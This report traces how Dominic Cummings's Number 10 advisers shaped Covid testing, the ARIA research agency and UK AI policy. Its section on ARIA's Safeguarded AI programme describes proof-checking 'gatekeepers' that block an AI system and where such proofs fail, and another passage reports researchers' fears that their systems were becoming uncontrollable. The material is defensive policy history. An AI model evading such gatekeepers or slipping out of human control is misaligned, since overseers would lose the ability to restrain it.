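None of the three had made a career in AI safety, though Warner came closest through his work at Faculty. Some people Cummings wanted may have refused to come. The Bureau and the magazine 1843 spoke to several technical leaders and entrepreneurs who had turned down requests to work on the government's digital projects, some because they did not want to help deliver Brexit. The job of government chief digital officer, which the government first advertised in September 2019, was still vacant in November 2020.

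### Data for Number 10

Warner's first task was to reorganise how the government used its statistics. Departments held separate records on education, income, benefits, migration, crime and health, and many were never linked. He wanted to join them into one system, as New Zealand had done. Officials could then check, for example, whether children from poor households who did well at school went on to earn more, without commissioning a new survey.

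Cummings also had a political use for this. The Treasury's control of budgets gives it a view of every department, and Number 10 has nothing comparable. The Bureau and 1843 interviewed 17 contractors, former officials and members of Cummings's team. According to the Bureau, he planned a unit in Number 10 that would receive data from across government, find out where departments were doing badly and base policy on the results. The Prime Minister could then have used the data to question a department's account of its own work.

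The departments had reasons to resist. Johnson wanted performance data from the National Health Service (NHS) to go straight to a dashboard in Downing Street. Simon Stevens, who ran the NHS in England, is said to have asked what use the Prime Minister would have for such detailed medical data. Number 10 got a simpler version. The Bureau does not identify who told it this, and a government spokesperson declined to comment.

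In July 2020 Number 10 advertised a £135,000-a-year job setting up the data unit. The unit was to have a data engineering team, a data science team, a group for longer analytical studies and a "skunkworks", a small group free to try experimental projects. It became 10 Data Science, or 10DS. Laura Gilbert, who had trained as a particle physicist, took charge of it that autumn.

10DS survived Cummings's departure. In February 2021 the political blog Guido Fawkes reported that the unit was recruiting for two more posts (*No 10 to beef up Cummings's data unit*, 2021). The new staff would advise on matters such as HS2, the high-speed railway then under construction, and the target of net zero carbon emissions. The unit was probably still small, since two vacancies in a large department would hardly have been news. Its survival is the clearest sign that part of the January programme outlasted Cummings.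 But the unit treated AI as the advertisement had, as a set of analytical methods, in this case for railways and emissions, and none of its known tasks concerned AGI or the safety of advanced systems.

The pandemic meanwhile took up much of the advisers' time. Warner attended meetings of SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the government in an emergency. In mid-March 2020 he and others in Number 10 concluded that the existing plan would let the virus overwhelm the NHS, and he helped Cummings explain this to Johnson. The government also used Faculty, Warner's former employer, and the American company Palantir to build a store of NHS patient data. The Bureau criticised the lack of transparency about these contracts but did not claim that Warner had any part in awarding them.

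### How rapid testing changed

Phillips had expected to work on improving science, but shortly before he started, Warner phoned and asked him to look for things the government was missing in its response to Covid. This is usually called red-teaming, where a group outside the normal chain of work looks for faults in a plan. Phillips spent about ten days in his parents' garden calling people in Britain and America, and asked each for five others who thought differently.

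They told him, among other things, that the government had the wrong idea of a good Covid test. Its standard was the PCR test, which laboratories use to detect tiny amounts of the virus's genetic material. Officials credited it with a sensitivity of 99%, meaning that it would detect 99 of every 100 infected people tested. In practice the test detected fewer, because people swabbed themselves badly or samples deteriorated. Phillips recalled that the rules banned any test less sensitive than PCR, which excluded quick, cheap tests that people could do at home.

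His contacts argued that this was the wrong comparison. A test cannot find anyone who does not take it, and a result that comes late gives an infected person time to infect others. A town of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are infected, can serve as an example:

1. Suppose the laboratory can process 10,000 tests, and the town gives them to people at random. They will reach about 100 of the infected and find 99.
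2. If everyone takes a quick test with a sensitivity of only 50%, it will find 500.
3. Now suppose that each infected person would go on spreading the virus for six more days. If a laboratory result takes two days, isolating the 99 people prevents at most 396 days of spreading. Quick results on the first day prevent up to 3,000.

The example understates the value of laboratory testing, because the government tested mainly people with symptoms rather than a random sample. If the 10,000 laboratory tests reached half of the infected, they would find 495 people, about as many as the mass test. The quick test's only advantage would then be its speed. It would prevent 3,000 days of spreading, compared with 1,980 for the laboratory tests. The argument for testing everyone was therefore strongest for people without symptoms, whom the existing system mostly missed.

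If the quick test also wrongly told three in every 1,000 healthy people that they were infected, it would give about 300 false positives in this town along with the 500 correct ones. False positives make up a larger share when infection is rarer. With only 100 people infected, the test would give 50 correct positives and still about 300 false ones. A laboratory test can check the positives afterwards, but that takes time. Phillips was aware of this problem, and he and his colleagues explained specificity (the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears) to Johnson.

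Phillips's account of the delay isn't quite consistent. At one point he said it took four or five months to get the system to recognise the argument, but he dated the discovery to April and the decisive meeting to July, about three months later. He complained that the officials who could change the policy lacked the scientific training to judge the argument, so they could only compare credentials. They followed the advice of major international bodies over that of a group of "weirdos and misfits". Their caution is understandable, since an official who cannot assess a technical argument usually does better to follow the World Health Organization than a neuroscientist who has just finished his doctorate.

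The change began when somebody in Number 10 asked Phillips in a corridor how worried he was about the coming winter. He said it could be much worse than the spring, with a lockdown of several months, and asked them to bring the important people together to find out what was wrong with his argument. He then wrote a paper for Cummings setting out what an opponent would have to refute. The July call that settled the matter included Vallance, deputy chief medical officer Jonathan Van-Tam, and directors of the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity.

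Phillips is the main source for this and was speaking four years later, but the government's public position moved in the direction he describes. In September 2020 Johnson announced that he wanted mass testing with simple, quick tests, and in November the government tried it in Liverpool. Among people without symptoms there, the quick tests found around 40% of the infections that PCR found, though they did better with people who were carrying a lot of virus. That was close to the 50% in Phillips's example, but it also supported critics' fears that infected people would get a negative result and stop being careful.

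Staff who had opposed the idea now had to run it, and Phillips remembers people asking for months why they were doing it at all. It started to make progress only when John Bell, the Regius Professor of Medicine at Oxford, began to champion it. Employment rules also kept some of the experts Phillips wanted from working on Covid full time, and at one point he offered to pay people out of his own salary.

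### What the Covid inquiry found

Phillips said the Covid-19 Inquiry had found a lot of groupthink in Britain's early response, and that people like him had been brought in to break it. The inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, does criticise groupthink, but it covers Britain's pandemic preparations before 2020. According to the report, ministers had heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and had not challenged it enough. It recommended that governments use outside red teams. This supports Phillips's method but does not show that he was right about testing.

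In its second report, published in November 2025, the inquiry examined political decisions during the pandemic and judged that the UK's governments had done "too little, too late". It accepted modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. On that evidence, Warner and the others who raised the alarm in mid-March were right but already late.

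The inquiry also described a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government, for which it held Cummings partly responsible. It said that the loudest people tended to prevail while others, particularly women, went unheard. This makes it harder to treat the testing case as a model, because Phillips succeeded because the most powerful adviser in the building decided to call a meeting. An official with an equally good argument but no such patron might have kept writing notes without effect. However, rather than simply impose the new policy, Cummings put the argument to scientists who could reject it, which is roughly what the inquiry thought had happened too rarely.

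### Conversations with AI researchers

In October 2023, the week before the British government's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Phillips wrote in The Spectator that his team in Number 10 "would often speak" with researchers at the forefront of AI and grew increasingly concerned. He wrote that researchers at technology companies believed they were much closer to superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, than anyone was saying in public. Some were frightened, he said, and did not know how to control their systems, which were doing things they could not understand or predict.

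If this is accurate, some people in Number 10 were hearing privately about the dangers of advanced AI well before most politicians took an interest. Phillips was in a position to know. The story is also plausible, because Cummings had been writing about the subject since before he took office and Phillips's job let him talk to scientists about almost anything.

Phillips's conversations with AI researchers are hard to date. He worked in government from April 2020 to September 2022, about 29 months, and Cummings was in Number 10 for only the first seven. The phrase "my time in No. 10" covers the periods before and after Cummings left, though it is natural to place the conversations in Cummings's time because Phillips called himself one of "Dominic Cummings's 'weirdos and misfits'". OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and much larger and more capable models followed over the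 next two years. Researchers might have voiced alarm about what their systems could do in the summer of 2020, but they had more reason to in 2022.

With hindsight, Phillips could also easily have remembered the worry as larger than it was in 2020, when it had been one of many. By October 2023 ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Phillips had also come to believe strongly that governments should act on the danger, so he had a reason to stress how early the warnings had come.

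He also said in 2023 that "nothing has been done for the last three to four years". That period starts in 2019 or 2020, so the complaint covers most or all of the time he and Cummings spent in Number 10. It can't be literally true of AI policy, since the government published an AI strategy in those years. He presumably meant the dangers of very advanced systems. People seldom exaggerate their own team's failures, so this remark is perhaps more believable than the other. The two remarks describe advisers who heard the warnings and worried about them, but did not manage to get the government to act.

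Contact with the AI industry is easier to confirm from records of the time than what people discussed. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, a company trying to build AGI, was certainly talking to the government's advisers, since he attended a SAGE meeting about Covid in March 2020. In the long Statecraft interview a year after the Spectator article, Phillips mentioned DeepMind only as an example of an unusually good research organisation and Hassabis as someone who could help to judge ARIA. The interviewer mostly asked about Covid and science funding, so Phillips had little occasion to say more.

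Official disclosures help even less. The government publishes ministers' meetings with outside organisations every quarter, but for special advisers the lists at that time covered only gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior people in the media. Any calls between Phillips and AI researchers would not have appeared there. The inquiry's exhibits include private messages and notebooks, but its lawyers chose them for what they showed about Covid. It remains unclear whether anyone ever briefed Johnson on AGI; a diary entry or a note to him from 2020 would settle the question.

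The testing case suggests one reason why worry alone might have led nowhere. Phillips knew which rule he wanted to change and had winter as a deadline, and the senior scientists agreed with him once somebody had brought them together. With AGI in 2020, experts disagreed about whether the danger was years or generations away, as Cummings had reported, and no British rule stood in the way of making it safer. An adviser would first have had to turn a researcher's fear into a specific request that officials could accept or refuse, such as money for alignment research or a duty on companies to tell the government what they were building.

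## Why did the advisers want a British ARPA, and what did they get?

On research funding, unlike on AGI, Cummings and Phillips had a specific request. They wanted Britain to set up an agency modelled on the ARPA of the 1960s, and they knew in some detail which rules it should be exempt from. They got most of what they wanted, but it took three and a half years, and Cummings had left long before the agency opened.

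### How ARPA worked in the 1960s

An ordinary research funder asks scientists for proposals, has a committee of other scientists rank them, and funds the best ones. ARPA mostly relied on programme managers instead of committees. Its director hired a few of them, gave each a field and a budget, and let them find people to fund. The agency had no laboratories of its own, so the managers paid for work at universities and companies.

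Cummings described the ARPA model to MPs on 17 March 2021, in the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021). He said it depended on people with good taste in ideas and in other people. Jack Ruina, an early director, found J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined everybody using computers directly and connecting them across the world. Licklider found Robert Taylor, who later helped to build Xerox PARC, the Californian laboratory where much of the modern personal computer began. Cummings said ARPA had spent only a few hundred million dollars on this over 15 years and had created tens of trillions in value. His second figure amounts to crediting ARPA with more or less the whole digital economy, including everything private companies later put into it.

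The ARPANET was the admirers' favourite example of how quickly ARPA could fund a project. Taylor said in several later interviews that he had three terminals in his office, each connected to a different distant computer, and wanted one network to replace them. By his account, he went to see Herzfeld, the director, in 1966 and left about twenty minutes later with the money. Phillips named Larry Roberts as the visitor, but Roberts was then at a laboratory in Massachusetts and didn't join ARPA until around the end of that year. Cummings correctly named Taylor in his evidence but was vague about the year.

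Phillips's mistake doesn't affect the argument about speed, but the story leaves out a lot. Licklider had been promoting a network inside ARPA since 1963, so neither the idea nor the person proposing it was new to Herzfeld. Herzfeld's million dollars only started the work, and the first computers did not exchange messages until 1969. People remember this conversation because it led to the internet, and they don't tell stories about the bad ideas that Herzfeld and other directors presumably approved just as quickly.

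In *Dominic Cummings on ARIA and research funding*, Kernohan objected to the history more broadly, writing that ARPA in the 1960s was mainly interested in counter-insurgency in Vietnam and that its leaders thought little of Licklider's computing work. If he is right, Cummings's model was a single office in a military agency, and that office did well partly because senior officials took little notice of it.

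### What was supposed to be wrong with British funding

Cummings complained that almost all science funders work in the same way, with the same kinds of committees and the same interest in published papers, and so get the same results. He showed the committee a diagram by Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about how science works. A small red area showed how funders operate now, and a much larger space around it showed other ways they could operate. A new agency would be worth having only if it tried something outside the red area.

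Cummings gave several examples. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist whose work in the 1980s helped to found quantum computing, asked his old funders whether they would support the same idea today, and they said no. Demis Hassabis had to go to California to raise money for DeepMind. Pure mathematicians had to fill in a form predicting the practical impact of their work. Cummings called the form nonsensical and said it took him 18 months to get rid of it, because it came back twice after officials had told him it was gone.

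Some of this was exaggerated. Cummings said the existing system could fund only work whose output was a paper, but Kernohan pointed out that the Medical Research Council had helped to fund the institute behind the Oxford Covid vaccine. The Deutsch example is better evidence because the people who would have made the decision answered the question themselves, although Cummings reported their answer second-hand.

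### From a living room to an Act of Parliament

Cummings told MPs that scientists had been suggesting a British ARPA for decades, and Phillips said much the same to Statecraft. According to the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), Phillips and others called for such an agency in a 2018 article for the Telegraph. This article probably brought him into contact with Alan Kay, a computer scientist from the original ARPA circle, who left a comment on something Phillips had co-written that year. Cummings also published a 47-page essay on the subject in 2018. He told MPs that he had visited Janelia, an American research campus, and brought over a young British neuroscientist who now worked in Number 10. He did not name the neuroscientist, but Phillips had worked at Janelia.

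Johnson came to see Cummings at home on Sunday 21 July 2019, three days before becoming Prime Minister, and asked him to come to Downing Street. By Cummings's account, he agreed on four conditions:

1. Johnson had to be "deadly serious" about getting Brexit done and avoiding a second referendum.
2. He had to double the science budget.
3. He had to create "some ARPA-like entity".
4. He had to support Cummings in changing how Whitehall and the Cabinet Office worked.

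Johnson replied, "Deal." AGI was not one of the four demands. Only he and Cummings were in the room, and Cummings gave this account twenty months later. Phillips also mentioned the demands, but he joined nine months after the meeting and presumably heard about it from Cummings. The story is believable because the government put the agency into the Queen's Speech in October 2019, less than three months after the meeting, while Brexit was taking up nearly all its time.

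The Conservatives then put the agency into their manifesto for the December election. Phillips remembered the pledge as £800 million for "high-risk, high-reward" research. He may have the wording slightly wrong, as the phrase in the Queen's Speech after the election, quoted by The Conversation, was "high-risk, high-payoff". He said the pledge was extremely useful because whenever an official objected that something was risky, the advisers could answer that the country had voted for risk. The Chancellor committed the £800 million in the March 2020 Budget.

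Cummings said science funding was his main work in January 2020, before Covid interrupted it for several months. When the work resumed, a group met twice a week in the Cabinet Room. It included Cummings, Phillips, Vallance, several officials and the head of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, which spends about £8 billion a year. Phillips singled out a junior official, Zak Lawton, for praise.

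In September or October 2020 the Treasury came back with new legal advice and suggested setting up the agency without an Act of Parliament. Cummings thought officials were afraid that if the law excused one body from their rules, every other body would want the same. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, asked why anyone was still debating this a year after the Queen's Speech had promised a bill. Cummings said it showed how hard Whitehall found the idea. The New Statesman noted that the agency still did not exist when he left in November.

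On his last day he gave Johnson a note, written with Vallance, about making science and technology a core part of every Prime Minister's job and moving the coordination of both to the centre of government. He said Johnson approved it immediately. Four months later Clark asked whether anyone was building the new team, and the official responsible for science at BEIS declined to speak for the Prime Minister. Her Secretary of State, Kwasi Kwarteng, said he had told Johnson he wanted BEIS to lead on science.

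The advisers did get their agency. The government announced the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on 19 February 2021, then published a bill at the beginning of March and a policy statement on 19 March. Parliament passed the ARIA Act in February 2022. That summer Ilan Gur, an American engineer who had run a fellowship for scientists starting companies, became chief executive, and Matt Clifford became chair. Cummings tweeted his approval of Gur's appointment. In January 2023 the science minister, George Freeman, announced that ARIA had been formally established, with £800 million in funding over four years, as Wilson reported in *The long shadow of Dominic Cummings might just start an invention boom*.

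### What the advisers designed

Phillips explained the advisers' approach with the motto "People, ideas, machines", from the American air force colonel John Boyd. He said government usually works in the opposite order, setting up consultations and a bureaucracy, then deciding on a plan, and finally looking for somebody to run it. The advisers did not specify how many programmes ARIA would have or how it should hire people, because they had decided to appoint very good leaders and let them work out the rest.

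As a result, ARIA had what Phillips called an "empty business case". A business case is the document in which a department tells the Treasury, often years ahead, what it will do with public money and what the country will get in return. This makes sense for a new road, but Cummings gave pure mathematics as an example of where it doesn't. Officials spent eight months emailing about a business case until he got them into a room and the Treasury admitted that it had made a mistake. For ARIA, the government would instead appoint a board that would be responsible for the money.

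The government also excused ARIA from public procurement law, the rules on how public bodies advertise and award contracts. Phillips said that the advisers used Covid to test each rule. They imagined that ARIA had to deal with the pandemic and asked whether it could buy rapid tests, gather the right experts and run a trial quickly. They tried to remove any rule that would have stopped it.

The UK government's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021), the policy statement, contains an imaginary example of how this should work:

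1. An engineer applies to be a programme manager because she wants to develop a personal flying vehicle.
2. Within weeks ARIA pays her £50,000 to spend three months on a full proposal.
3. If the proposal succeeds, she gets a job and £20 million over five years.
4. She pays universities to work on light materials and companies to work on fuel. Each decision needs only two approvals, from her office director and the chief executive.
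5. She visits the projects often, stops those that are failing and moves their money elsewhere.
6. After five years she leaves, and ARIA's staff help her pass the technology to companies that might use it.

The government justified exempting ARIA from freedom of information law by saying that the agency would be small and that answering requests would be a burden. This isn't very convincing, since the law applies to parish councils, many of which have a single part-time clerk. The better argument is probably that researchers and managers will take fewer risks if they expect newspapers to report their failures, but the government did not make that argument in the policy statement.

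Phillips and his colleagues also added a clause that lets a Secretary of State close ARIA after ten years without needing a new Act. The clause gives slow research time to produce results, and makes the agency easier to close if it turns out like every other funder. Phillips wanted former DARPA directors and technologists such as Hassabis to judge it then, because he expected management consultants to look for tidy processes instead of good people.

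Cummings wanted a director, at most four trustees and no ministers involved in spending decisions, but he did not get everything he wanted. He told MPs the bill had too many restrictions. Graham Stringer, a Labour member of the committee, thought the bill would let ministers take complete control. Kwarteng replied that a body spending public money needed some oversight and that ministers would not choose projects. Ministers kept a power to stop work that threatened national security.

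### The objections

Terence Kealey, a biochemist who opposes government funding of science, attacked the whole plan on the day it was announced. In *History suggests the 'British ARPA' will be a wasteful failure*, Kealey (2021) argued that ARPA's scientists had turned an agency for technology into one for pure science. A Pentagon study traced 20 weapons systems to about 700 pieces of research, only two of them pure science. Congress then restricted what the agency could fund, through amendments Senator Mike Mansfield proposed in 1969 and 1973. Many of the agency's computer scientists left for Xerox PARC, a private laboratory. Kealey argued that they began to be useful only then, and that the lesson of ARPA is that the state should let scientists go.

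The government answered that public research raises productivity and that the benefits spread well beyond those who pay for it. Phillips added that companies rarely pay for work that is many years from making a profit, and gave the example of early DARPA money for mRNA vaccines. Kealey disputes the general evidence, citing an OECD study which he says found that public research spending tends, if anything, to slow growth. But his own example supports the government's case more than he acknowledges, because the people PARC hired had trained for years on ARPA's money, and the ARPANET was running before the second amendment. The weapons study can't settle the question either, because it counted only contributions to weapons. The history suggests that early public money and later private money worked well together, although it can't show what companies would have done without ARPA.

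Labour wanted ARIA to have a mission, as ARPA did. Phillips replied that if you had given ARPA a mission and targets when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, nobody would have written down "create the personal computing industry". If ministers already know what they want, they can ask UKRI for it. This is a good argument against setting targets but a weaker one against having any purpose, because the original ARPA was meant to protect the United States from technological surprise. Cummings was closer to Labour than Phillips on this. He suggested a mission of speeding up scientific discovery and gaining an advantage for Britain in some fields, but wanted to keep it "broad and vague".

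A related worry was that ARIA had no customer. Salisbury, writing on a London School of Economics blog, noted that ARPA belonged to the Department of Defense, which could buy what ARPA's researchers produced. Later American copies seem to support this point. The intelligence agencies' version, which had a clear customer, did well, while the energy version struggled. Clark had called the British plan "a brand in search of a product". *UK ARPA*, a post on the science policy blog Soft Machines, also asked who the customers would be and warned that they should not be academics.

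Cummings replied that the veterans he had talked to thought ARPA got worse when it became more narrowly military in the 1970s. Kwarteng said the Ministry of Defence already had its own research, and the government hoped that ARIA would work with several departments. Neither reply quite answers Salisbury, because the ARPA that Cummings admired was part of the Pentagon throughout, and the military budget paid for Licklider's projects even if the generals did not choose them. ARIA would instead have to find buyers for each programme separately.

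Carol Monaghan, a Scottish National Party MP, asked how extreme freedom could avoid becoming extreme cronyism. Ministers had recently been criticised over pandemic contracts that went to people with political connections. Cummings said that the existing rules had failed in the pandemic, so adding more would be the wrong lesson. He again cited General Groves, who spent about 2% of American GDP on the atomic bomb (Cummings had said 1% in 2019), often with only a handshake, and whose accounts were so clean that they astonished Congress. Monaghan objected that Groves had a single target, which ARIA would lack. She could have added that Groves was working in wartime, and that one general's honesty doesn't show how people usually behave when nobody checks their spending.

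Phillips answered more carefully, describing meetings in which everyone agreed that a rule meant to protect value for money would reduce it, then kept the rule so that they could tell a parliamentary committee they had followed the process. ARIA would still have to publish accounts and an annual report, and the National Audit Office would audit it every year. These are real checks, but they come after the money is spent. Without freedom of information requests, outsiders also depend more on what ARIA chooses to publish.

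The last objection came from ARIA's supporters, who thought it had too little money. DARPA spends over $3 billion a year. Cummings told MPs that £800 million was enough to begin with, that the budget might eventually reach £3–5 billion a year, and that freedom mattered more than money. Phillips was more worried. ARIA has a broader remit than DARPA, and he thought that in ten years people might not be able to tell whether the idea had failed or ARIA had funded too few projects.

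Cummings guessed that a third of projects might work brilliantly, but added that the odds were probably worse. At £20 million each, as in the government's example, £800 million would pay for 40 programmes. If one programme in ten is a great success, the chance that none of the 40 would be is under 2%. At £59 million each, which is what ARIA has committed to its programme on AI safety, the same money would pay for 13, and the chance of no great success rises to about 25%. A minister could then close a well-run agency that had only been unlucky.

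### AI in the founding papers

The March 2021 policy statement mentions artificial intelligence once by name, alongside quantum computing and robotics, as an example of a technology with many uses. It also credits DARPA with the voice recognition in Apple's Siri. It does not mention AGI, alignment or existential risk. The bill required ARIA to have regard to economic growth, innovation and quality of life.

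ARIA could also have taken up AI as one of the government's grand challenges. According to Kernohan, Kwarteng said BEIS would set "tramlines" for ARIA, based on the existing list of these challenges, which ARIA could adopt, change or ignore. The list included AI and data, but that challenge was mainly about industry.

Cummings was even less inclined to bring AI in. He told the committee that he would not put "buzzwords like AI, quantum, net zero" into the agency's mission. When Monaghan then asked him which threats justified spending more on science, he named pandemics, engineered pandemics and nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, but not AGI, which he had written about at length two years earlier. He brought up AI twice more, saying that China was spending vast sums on it and citing DeepMind as the kind of company a British funder ought to have backed.

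ARIA's design partly explains the omission of AI safety. An agency that chooses its own subjects cannot have one written into its founding papers, and Cummings said he was deliberately keeping his own ideas out of ARIA. But he made an exception for pandemics, suggesting that the agency might pay for home testing, genetic sequencing and vaccine supply chains. A year into Covid that was an obvious choice, and MPs would have found it easier to accept than a warning about machines more intelligent than people. Cummings may still have been worried about AGI, but he did not use ARIA to address it, either in the papers or when MPs gave him the chance.

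### Safeguarded AI

ARIA nevertheless announced an AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, in April 2024, with a budget of £59 million. It put David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", in charge. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), he proposed safeguards that would reduce the risks of the most advanced AI and make it reliable enough for critical work. The Next Web's *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024) reported that ARIA wanted standards like those in nuclear power and passenger aviation.

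Developers normally test an AI system on many cases and hope that it will behave as well on the next one. Dalrymple wanted a mathematical proof instead. For an AI that helps to run an electricity grid, the method would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid, including what they are uncertain about, such as tomorrow's demand.
2. They state what counts as safe, for example that the chance of a blackout in the next day must stay below one in a million.
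3. The AI proposes a way of controlling the grid, together with a proof that it meets this limit in the model.
4. A much simpler program checks the proof. If the proof fails, a "gatekeeper" blocks the AI and a cautious backup takes over.

The method is attractive because checking a proof is comparatively easy, even though finding one may be very hard. People need to trust the checker, the model and the definition of safety, but not the AI. The model and the definition are the method's weakest parts. If the engineers forget that a storm can bring down several power lines at once, the proof will be valid for their model but not for the real grid. This problem may be manageable for a grid, but for an AI that talks to millions of people, nobody knows how to write the model or define harm precisely.

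The programme has changed a great deal since. ARIA had planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the programme's machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that AI had improved faster than he expected, so ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do much of this work. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably not select any of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked what would happen if they stopped. Dalrymple agreed to stop, and when they called Gur, he readily agreed too.

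The £18 million went to the tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he stayed on as an adviser. Ammann gave another reason for the change of plan in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the programme's thesis. The first plan was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind gatekeepers, but she wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely.

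The programme now mainly aims to have large numbers of AI agents write software and prove it secure. A DARPA project led by Kathleen Fisher, who has since succeeded Gur as ARIA's chief executive, set a precedent. Her teams proved parts of a helicopter's software correct, and it withstood sustained attack by professional hackers. People used to take far too long to produce such proofs for large systems, and Ammann hopes AI will change this. On 4 September 2026 ARIA opened a rolling call for teams to build such software in eight-week cycles while a separate team tries to break it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

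Nothing on the public record suggests that Safeguarded AI resulted from Cummings's worry about AGI. Neither he nor Phillips is known to have asked for it, and Phillips didn't mention it in the Statecraft interview, given a few months after the launch, although he discussed ARIA at length. The founders might have had some influence through appointments, since Vallance sat on the panels that interviewed ARIA's leaders, and Gur and Clifford sometimes asked Phillips for advice. But by 2024 the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and a funder with no connection to Cummings might well have taken up the subject.

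The advisers' main contribution was probably the freedom they gave ARIA's staff. ARIA wrote that little research had gone into guarantees of this kind because people considered them impossible or impractical, and that sort of judgement usually leads a committee to reject a proposal. One programme director could still commit £59 million to the idea, and could cancel almost a third of the plan after a conversation and a phone call. Cummings and Phillips admired very similar freedom in Herzfeld's office.

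The same freedom let the programme move away from the danger Cummings had described in 2019. The 2024 plan was meant to keep powerful AI systems within limits set by people. The 2026 version mostly uses AI to protect other software from attack, which should make society harder to damage but doesn't control the most capable systems. Ammann lists the extent to which the programme can rely on AI agents remaining steerable up to 2030 as an open question, so its success still depends partly on other people's progress with alignment.

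## Did the interest reach the government's AI policy documents?

The interest reached official AI policy in September 2021, when ministers said in the UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Seven months earlier, the government had not mentioned the subject in its response to a House of Lords committee on AI.

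The test is whether the government discussed a machine pursuing aims that nobody intended, or a catastrophe on the scale Cummings had written about in 2019. A keyword search can mislead, because in these papers "safe" usually describes data, public services or ordinary products, and "align" mostly refers to budgets, standards or allies.

### Research policy while Cummings was there

Research funding was the first of the advisers' interests to appear in print. The Conservative manifesto of November 2019 contained the £800 million pledge for high-risk research. The manifesto was a party document, so it shows what Johnson's team wanted before any department had agreed.

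The Business Secretary, Alok Sharma, launched the next document, the *UK Research and Development Roadmap*, on 1 July 2020, when Cummings, Warner, Phillips and Mirza were all in Number 10. It promised at least £800 million for an independent funding body, modelled on ARPA, that would cut bureaucracy and look for technologies in which Britain could lead the world. It also repeated the Chancellor's promise to raise public research spending to £22 billion a year by 2024–25. Cummings had asked Johnson for both a new agency and a much bigger science budget.

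Parts of the roadmap read like Cummings's complaints about research funders. The roadmap says that decisions took too long, that researchers had to play safe to protect their careers, that pressure to publish in "top" journals might be narrowing their work, and that few funders backed "people not projects". He may have influenced these passages, but many working scientists said the same things, and the roadmap also has long chapters on regional growth and workplace culture that sound nothing like him.

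In the roadmap, the UK Government treated AI as a "disruptive" technology that would affect society and defence, as a new industry alongside quantum computing and robotics, and as something for departments to buy. The chapters on research, people and innovation do not mention AGI. The closest they come to Cummings's wider worry is a remark that Covid had shown how vulnerable the world was to "systemic risks", followed by the examples of climate change and the loss of habitats and species. The roadmap did propose more horizon scanning, which means looking for developments that might matter in future, but the aim was to spot Britain's emerging strengths early and exploit them. In September 2021 the government proposed horizon scanning again, this time for AI safety.

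The government updated the web version of the roadmap on 21 January 2021, two months after Cummings left, so that version is slightly better evidence of policy at that date than of the exact wording in July.

### The AI Council's roadmap

The UK AI Council had more reason to discuss AGI, because AI was its whole subject. It published its *AI Roadmap* on 6 January 2021, after about half a year's work, drawing on the views of its members and more than 100 other experts. The Council mainly asked for a national AI strategy, and it made 16 recommendations about what the strategy should include.

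In its roadmap, the Council urged the government to plan for "the next 10-50 years". Shane Legg of DeepMind had given human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, well within that period. But the roadmap contains nothing about AGI, extinction or catastrophe.

The UK AI Council's paper does discuss safety in other senses. The Council suggested a "moonshot", a research programme with one ambitious goal, to develop methods for AI that was safe, ethical, reproducible and explainable, meaning that people could understand its decisions. Such research might well help with the alignment problem, since a developer who can see how a system reaches its decisions is more likely to notice that it is pursuing the wrong aim. But the Council's stated reason was that these methods would speed up the use of AI across the economy. The Council described AI as a means of detecting attacks in its section on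 defence, and in its section on schools it wanted children to learn enough to resist both hype and "misplaced fear".

The Council cannot have left out AGI through ignorance, because the people it thanked for contributing included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Vallance, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had published a book in 2019 about the danger of machines that pursue the wrong objective. The acknowledgements do not record what they said. Russell may have raised the subject and failed to persuade the others, or he may have kept to the questions about skills, data and investment that national strategies usually cover. The Council was also writing for a government in the middle of a pandemic, and its members could reasonably have feared that a recommendation about AGI would make its other recommendations look less serious.

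### The reply to the Lords

On 22 February 2021, three days after announcing ARIA, the UK government sent Parliament its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the official answer to a report by peers. Caroline Dinenage, a minister at DCMS, and Amanda Solloway, the science minister at BEIS, signed the covering letter. The reply covers public trust, ethics, jobs, regulators, visas and autonomous weapons, but does not mention AGI or catastrophic risk.

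The absence of AGI here is weaker evidence than the AI Council's omission of it. The Council could choose its own subjects, while the ministers were responding to the peers' recommendations one by one, and none of those concerned AGI. Ministers seldom raise new concerns in this kind of document.

Two details in the text have only a superficial connection to existential risk and AI alignment. The UK Government cited a survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that had done as much as any other to make existential risk an academic subject, as evidence that Britain was attracting talent. It used the survey's findings on where AI researchers expected to work, what attracted them to a country and how serious a problem visas were. In the survey, 35% chose Britain as a likely destination and 58% chose the United States. The term "non-aligned" also appears in a table of definitions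 of autonomous weapons, where it refers to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that speak together at the United Nations.

The peers had asked for a five-year AI strategy and a Cabinet committee to approve it. The ministers replied that they were still considering the AI Council's call for a strategy. The government therefore added AGI to its published AI policy within seven months of this reply.

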